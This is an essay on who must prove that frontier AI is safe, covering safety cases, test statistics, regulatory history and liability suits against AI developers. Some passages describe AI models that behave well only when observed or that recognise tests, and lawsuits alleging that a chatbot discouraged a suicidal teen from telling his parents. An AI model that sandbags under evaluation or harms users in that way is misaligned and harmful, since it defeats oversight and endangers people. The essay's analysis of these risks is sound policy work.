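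In practice, testers often have to show that a model is dangerous. An outside team gets the model for a few weeks, and if it finds nothing dangerous, people treat the model as safe. But the team may have run out of time or never thought of the right test. The developer knows the model better, has a larger budget and profits from the release. If missing evidence of safety counts against the developer, the developer also has a reason to invent better tests.

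The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The limits for AI are only illustrations. They also lack a time period, which makes a large difference. If ten developers each release five models a year, and each release carries a 1 in 100,000 risk, the total yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000.

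### What a developer could offer as evidence

The most obvious evidence is how the model behaves when people try to make it do harm. But good behaviour isn't enough, because a model might behave well only when it detects that someone is watching. *Affirmative safety* therefore suggests also testing the developer's tools for looking inside models. Testers could prepare 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when observed. All 100 would give the same answers to the chosen questions, so the developer would have to identify the deceptive models by examining their internal calculations.

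Regulators could also ask how well the company protects its weights from thieves, how its managers respond to safety concerns, and how quickly it could withdraw a model in an emergency.

A developer can combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several forms of argument. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer must argue that its safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it.

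For biological weapons, a developer might start by showing that scientists using the model with its safeguards off do no better at the hardest steps of making a weapon than scientists with textbooks. If they do better, the developer has to show that its filters block requests for this help and that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters. A reviewer who finds the weights badly guarded can reject the argument, however good the filters are.

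The company writes its own safety case and wants it to conclude that the system is safe, so the case is useful only if somebody independent tries to find the mistakes in it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

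### Whether the rule would amount to a ban

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so critics think that requiring developers to prove safety before release would amount to a ban on frontier AI. Supporters reply that proof in law has never meant certainty. Lawmakers can decide how much evidence to require separately from who must supply it. Some supporters want developers to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, as prosecutors must prove guilt, but a law could instead require them to show only that a model is more likely than not to be safe.

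The critics are probably right about the strictest version. *Affirmative safety* itself acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. If the risk limit is 1 in 100,000 and the developer must be almost certain of meeting it, a very capable model may have no way to pass. Some supporters would accept that result because they think a developer that can't show its model is safe should wait. They and the critics then disagree about whether the harm from waiting outweighs the risk of release, and replacing "prove" with "provide evidence" won't settle that.

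Another worry is that a strict rule would hold back a careful developer and let a careless one release its model first. This seems unlikely among companies under the same law, since the careless one would find it harder to prove its model safe. The objection is stronger between countries, because a government can stop foreign companies from selling an untested model to its residents but can't stop them from building one or publishing the weights.

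### What 300 clean tests can show

Who has the burden matters most when evidence is thin, and a large number of tests can still be thin evidence. Suppose the law allows a model to help with a certain kind of cyberattack in at most 0.1% of requests. Testers send 300 requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that testers can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

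(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

This is ten times the legal limit, so the developer can't show that its model complies. But the regulator can't show that the model breaks the limit either, because it has never seen the model fail.

| Failures in 300 tests | If the developer must prove the rate is below 0.1% | If the regulator must prove the rate is above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not released | Released |
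| One | Not released | Released |
| Two or more | Not released | Not released |

One failure doesn't show that a model exceeds the limit, since a model exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 26% of such trials. It would fail twice or more in only 4% of them, so two failures are enough for the regulator to conclude that the tested model exceeds the limit.

Both rules lead to serious mistakes with so few tests. When the regulator has the burden of proof, a model that fails five times as often as the law allows is still released 56% of the time, while when the developer has it, even a model that never fails stays unreleased.

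A developer can escape this default by testing more. About 3,000 tests without a failure could show that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If a computer can run and mark the tests, that might take an afternoon. If each test takes an expert an hour, 20 experts would need about a month. Even when a model's failure rate is below 0.1%, the developer may need more tests to show it, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.01% still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. After one failure, the developer would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure.

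The number of clean tests required also depends on the standard of proof. A regulator that asked for 50% confidence instead of 95% would need only about 700. A limit of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence would require about 300,000. No number of such tests is enough for disasters, because nobody can release a model 300,000 times and count how often a biological attack follows, so the strictest limits need a safety case as well as test results.

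The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the 300 requests are rewordings of the same question, they may reveal little more than one request would. Real attackers also keep trying, and someone who makes 1,000 different attempts against a model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The model may also behave differently during a test. *Affirmative safety* cites evidence that AI systems sometimes recognise tests, and warns that this could make the results unreliable. Volkswagen exploited the same weakness in emissions testing. Software in its diesel cars detected an official test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which more laboratory tests would not have revealed.

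### What happened with drugs, cars and chemicals

American drug law has used both defaults. From 1938, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling after 60 days if officials did nothing. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

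The new rule removed many useless drugs. When officials applied it to products already on sale, they found 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. The rule also seems to have reduced the supply of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) reported that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16, and concluded that patients lost more than they gained. He probably overestimated the law's effect, because the number had begun to fall before 1962.

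Approval also does not guarantee safety. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 32% later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public alert. Trials with a few thousand patients can miss a rare side effect, just as 300 tests can miss a rare failure.

American car makers certify their own cars. The government writes the safety standards, buys some cars to check them, and must prove a defect to force a company to recall a model. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2015) compared crash data and found that cars built to European rules protected people better in front and side crashes, while American ones did better in rollovers. It is hard to attribute these differences to who has to prove safety, because the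 two systems also have different standards.

Self-certification can leave a dangerous product on the road for years. General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first learned of the problem. The company's compensation fund linked the fault to 124 deaths. Still, self-certification works tolerably well for cars because the standards are precise, an official can repeat a crash test, and owners can bring a faulty car back. Tests for dangerous AI are much less settled, and a developer can't recall published weights.

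Chemical regulation provides the clearest comparison. Under a 1976 US law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before it could order a company to test it, and the EPA often needed the test results to show this. The US Government Accountability Office (2005) found that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on sale when it began its reviews, and had restricted only five. A company could also start selling a new chemical after 90 days if the agency didn't act. Congress changed this rule in 2016, and the EPA must now reach a decision on a new chemical before a company can sell it.

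Since 2007 the European Union has put the burden of proving safety on companies, which can't sell substantial quantities of a chemical unless they register it with safety data. They have registered more than 20,000 substances. But the European Chemicals Agency has found important information missing from most of the registrations it has examined closely. This overstates how common the problem is, because the agency tends to pick suspicious ones, but many companies did register with incomplete data and keep selling. Giving companies the burden of proof produced far more data than the American rule did, but it protects people only when somebody has the staff and the power to reject bad evidence. The same would be true of AI. A law such as S.5061 would leave the burden with officials, because it would give them access to a model but no power to refuse it.

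### What an injured person has to prove

After harm, the ordinary rule puts the burden on the person who suffered it. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains what such a person has to prove in an American negligence claim, each to a likelihood of more than 50%. Suppose a man follows a chatbot's advice to mix two cleaning products and damages his lungs. To win against the developer, he must show that:

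1. The developer owed him a duty of care, which companies rarely dispute.
2. It failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping an obvious test.
3. He would not have been hurt if it had taken that care.
4. The harm was foreseeable and not too remote.
5. He suffered a kind of injury that the law recognises, such as damage to his body or property.

Much of the evidence is in the developer's files. The man can't know what the developer tested until he sues and a court orders it to hand over documents.

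A developer can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a lack of due care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The ruling could matter for AI companies that aim only to stay close to their rivals on safety. The paper also argues that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight, because a court can use them to define reasonable care.

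Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in 2025. According to *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted, and that he had significant risk factors before he used it. The family's lawyer replies that ChatGPT also discouraged him from telling his parents, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

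Both accounts could be true. The parents don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003), the company's negligence only has to be "a substantial factor" in causing the harm. But they still have to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of everything else in their son's life.

Proving fault is harder still when a user hurts somebody else. A woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

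van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that AI companies' own warnings about misuse will make it harder for them to call it unforeseeable. They add that courts have sometimes protected companies anyway, as with gun makers. Some victims never get as far as that argument. A woman whose bank password a thief stole with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved.

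State governments can avoid part of this problem. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly claiming that the company called its products safe when they were harmful. To win such a claim, a state generally has to prove that the company misled the public, but not that a chatbot caused a particular death. But such a case may end in penalties and court orders instead of full compensation for a victim.

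### When the manufacturer has to prove its design was sound

Product liability can move part of the burden. In 1970 Ray Barker was operating a loader on a building site in California when the load seemed to tip. He jumped out, and falling lumber struck him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilising arms and a roll bar, and the manufacturer blamed his inexperience.

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put the burden on the manufacturer because manufacturers know the most about technical matters such as the cost of a safer design.

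This reasoning fits AI well because an outsider would struggle to show that a safer chatbot was feasible when even developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Under *Barker*, that uncertainty would count against the developer. But the claimant must first prove causation, which is the main difficulty in a case like the Raines'.

It also applies only if a chatbot is a product. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in the coordinated California cases, which include the Raines', according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In a Florida case about a boy's death, a federal judge let product claims against Character.AI proceed over the app's design, but not over the ideas or expressions in its chats, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under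 Strict Liability Law*.

A California court took the opposite view of social media, deciding that the platforms were not products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* criticises that decision. The jury therefore never considered the product claims, but in March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. The classification doesn't always decide the result, since the claimant won anyway, but it determines who loses when the evidence about the design is evenly balanced.

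### The European rules from December 9, 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage.

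The directive then makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists three situations in which the court must presume a defect:

- The manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The damage results from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

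If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If the case is so technical that proving a defect, causation or both would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that they are likely, and the court must then presume them.

Suppose the man who mixed the cleaning products lives in Lyon and asks for the developer's test records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. This works like a penalty default, since the developer can avoid the presumption by revealing what it knows. It can also rebut the presumption with evidence. Bird & Bird's *Has the revised Product Liability Directive reversed the burden of proof* calls the rule on refusing disclosure a substantial change, though the European Commission maintains that the burden stays with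 the claimant. The Commission is right that the claimant starts with the burden of proof, but a developer that hides its records could lose a case it would previously have won.

CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) points out that how much the directive helps claimants will depend on national laws and judges. The presumption that applies when a product breaks safety rules also depends on those rules being in force, so the EU's delay to its duties for high-risk AI delays this help as well. A developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. This defence could become important for frontier models.

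The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination or losses from fraud carried out with AI-written messages. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those claims by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents had argued that it overlapped with the product rules and the AI Act. The product rules don't cover discrimination or this kind of fraud, though, so those victims depend on what their national law lets them prove.

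### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the American policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposes letting developers avoid some of these lawsuits by opting in to supervision in advance. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards, and a developer could choose one of these bodies and submit to regular audits. In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

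The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if one escaped during testing. The government could withdraw a private body's licence for negligence, and every developer that relied on that body would then lose protection.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and attract lobbying from every industry that AI threatens, while competing private bodies could try different methods. He also compares AI to the telephone network, where nobody can sue the phone company over a fraudster's call. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company can't realistically listen to every call for fraud, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help with it.

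The offer is worth little to developers unless they already face a serious risk of losing in court. Suppose certification costs $10 million a year, and a developer expects a 20% chance each year of losing $200 million in a misuse case. Its expected annual loss is $40 million, so it joins. If courts rarely blame developers for misuse and the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is $4 million and it stays out.

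Competition between private bodies could also lower standards, since developers would prefer an easy audit, as the plants in Gujarat did when they chose their own auditors. The threat to withdraw a body's licence might not prevent this, because if one body certified most of the industry, officials would hesitate to strip all those companies of protection at once. Some supporters of the general idea would make each body put up capital that it could lose, publish its test methods and results, and require developers to carry insurance.

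The most serious problem is that the developer decides whether to opt in, but other people lose the right to sue it for ordinary negligence. Suppose a pensioner loses her savings to a fraudster who used the developer's chatbot. She had no say in whether the developer joined, but if it did, she would have to prove gross negligence to recover money from it, and the fraudster probably can't repay her.

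American nuclear law made a similar bargain but gave victims more in return. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available but ensures that victims would get that money quickly. An AI law could likewise require certified developers to pay into a compensation fund. Or it could still let victims sue, but have courts presume that a certified developer had been careful unless the victim showed otherwise. Ball suggests something like this for the largest harms. Extending the presumption to smaller harms would still reward developers for accepting audits, and the pensioner could win if the audit had missed something obvious.
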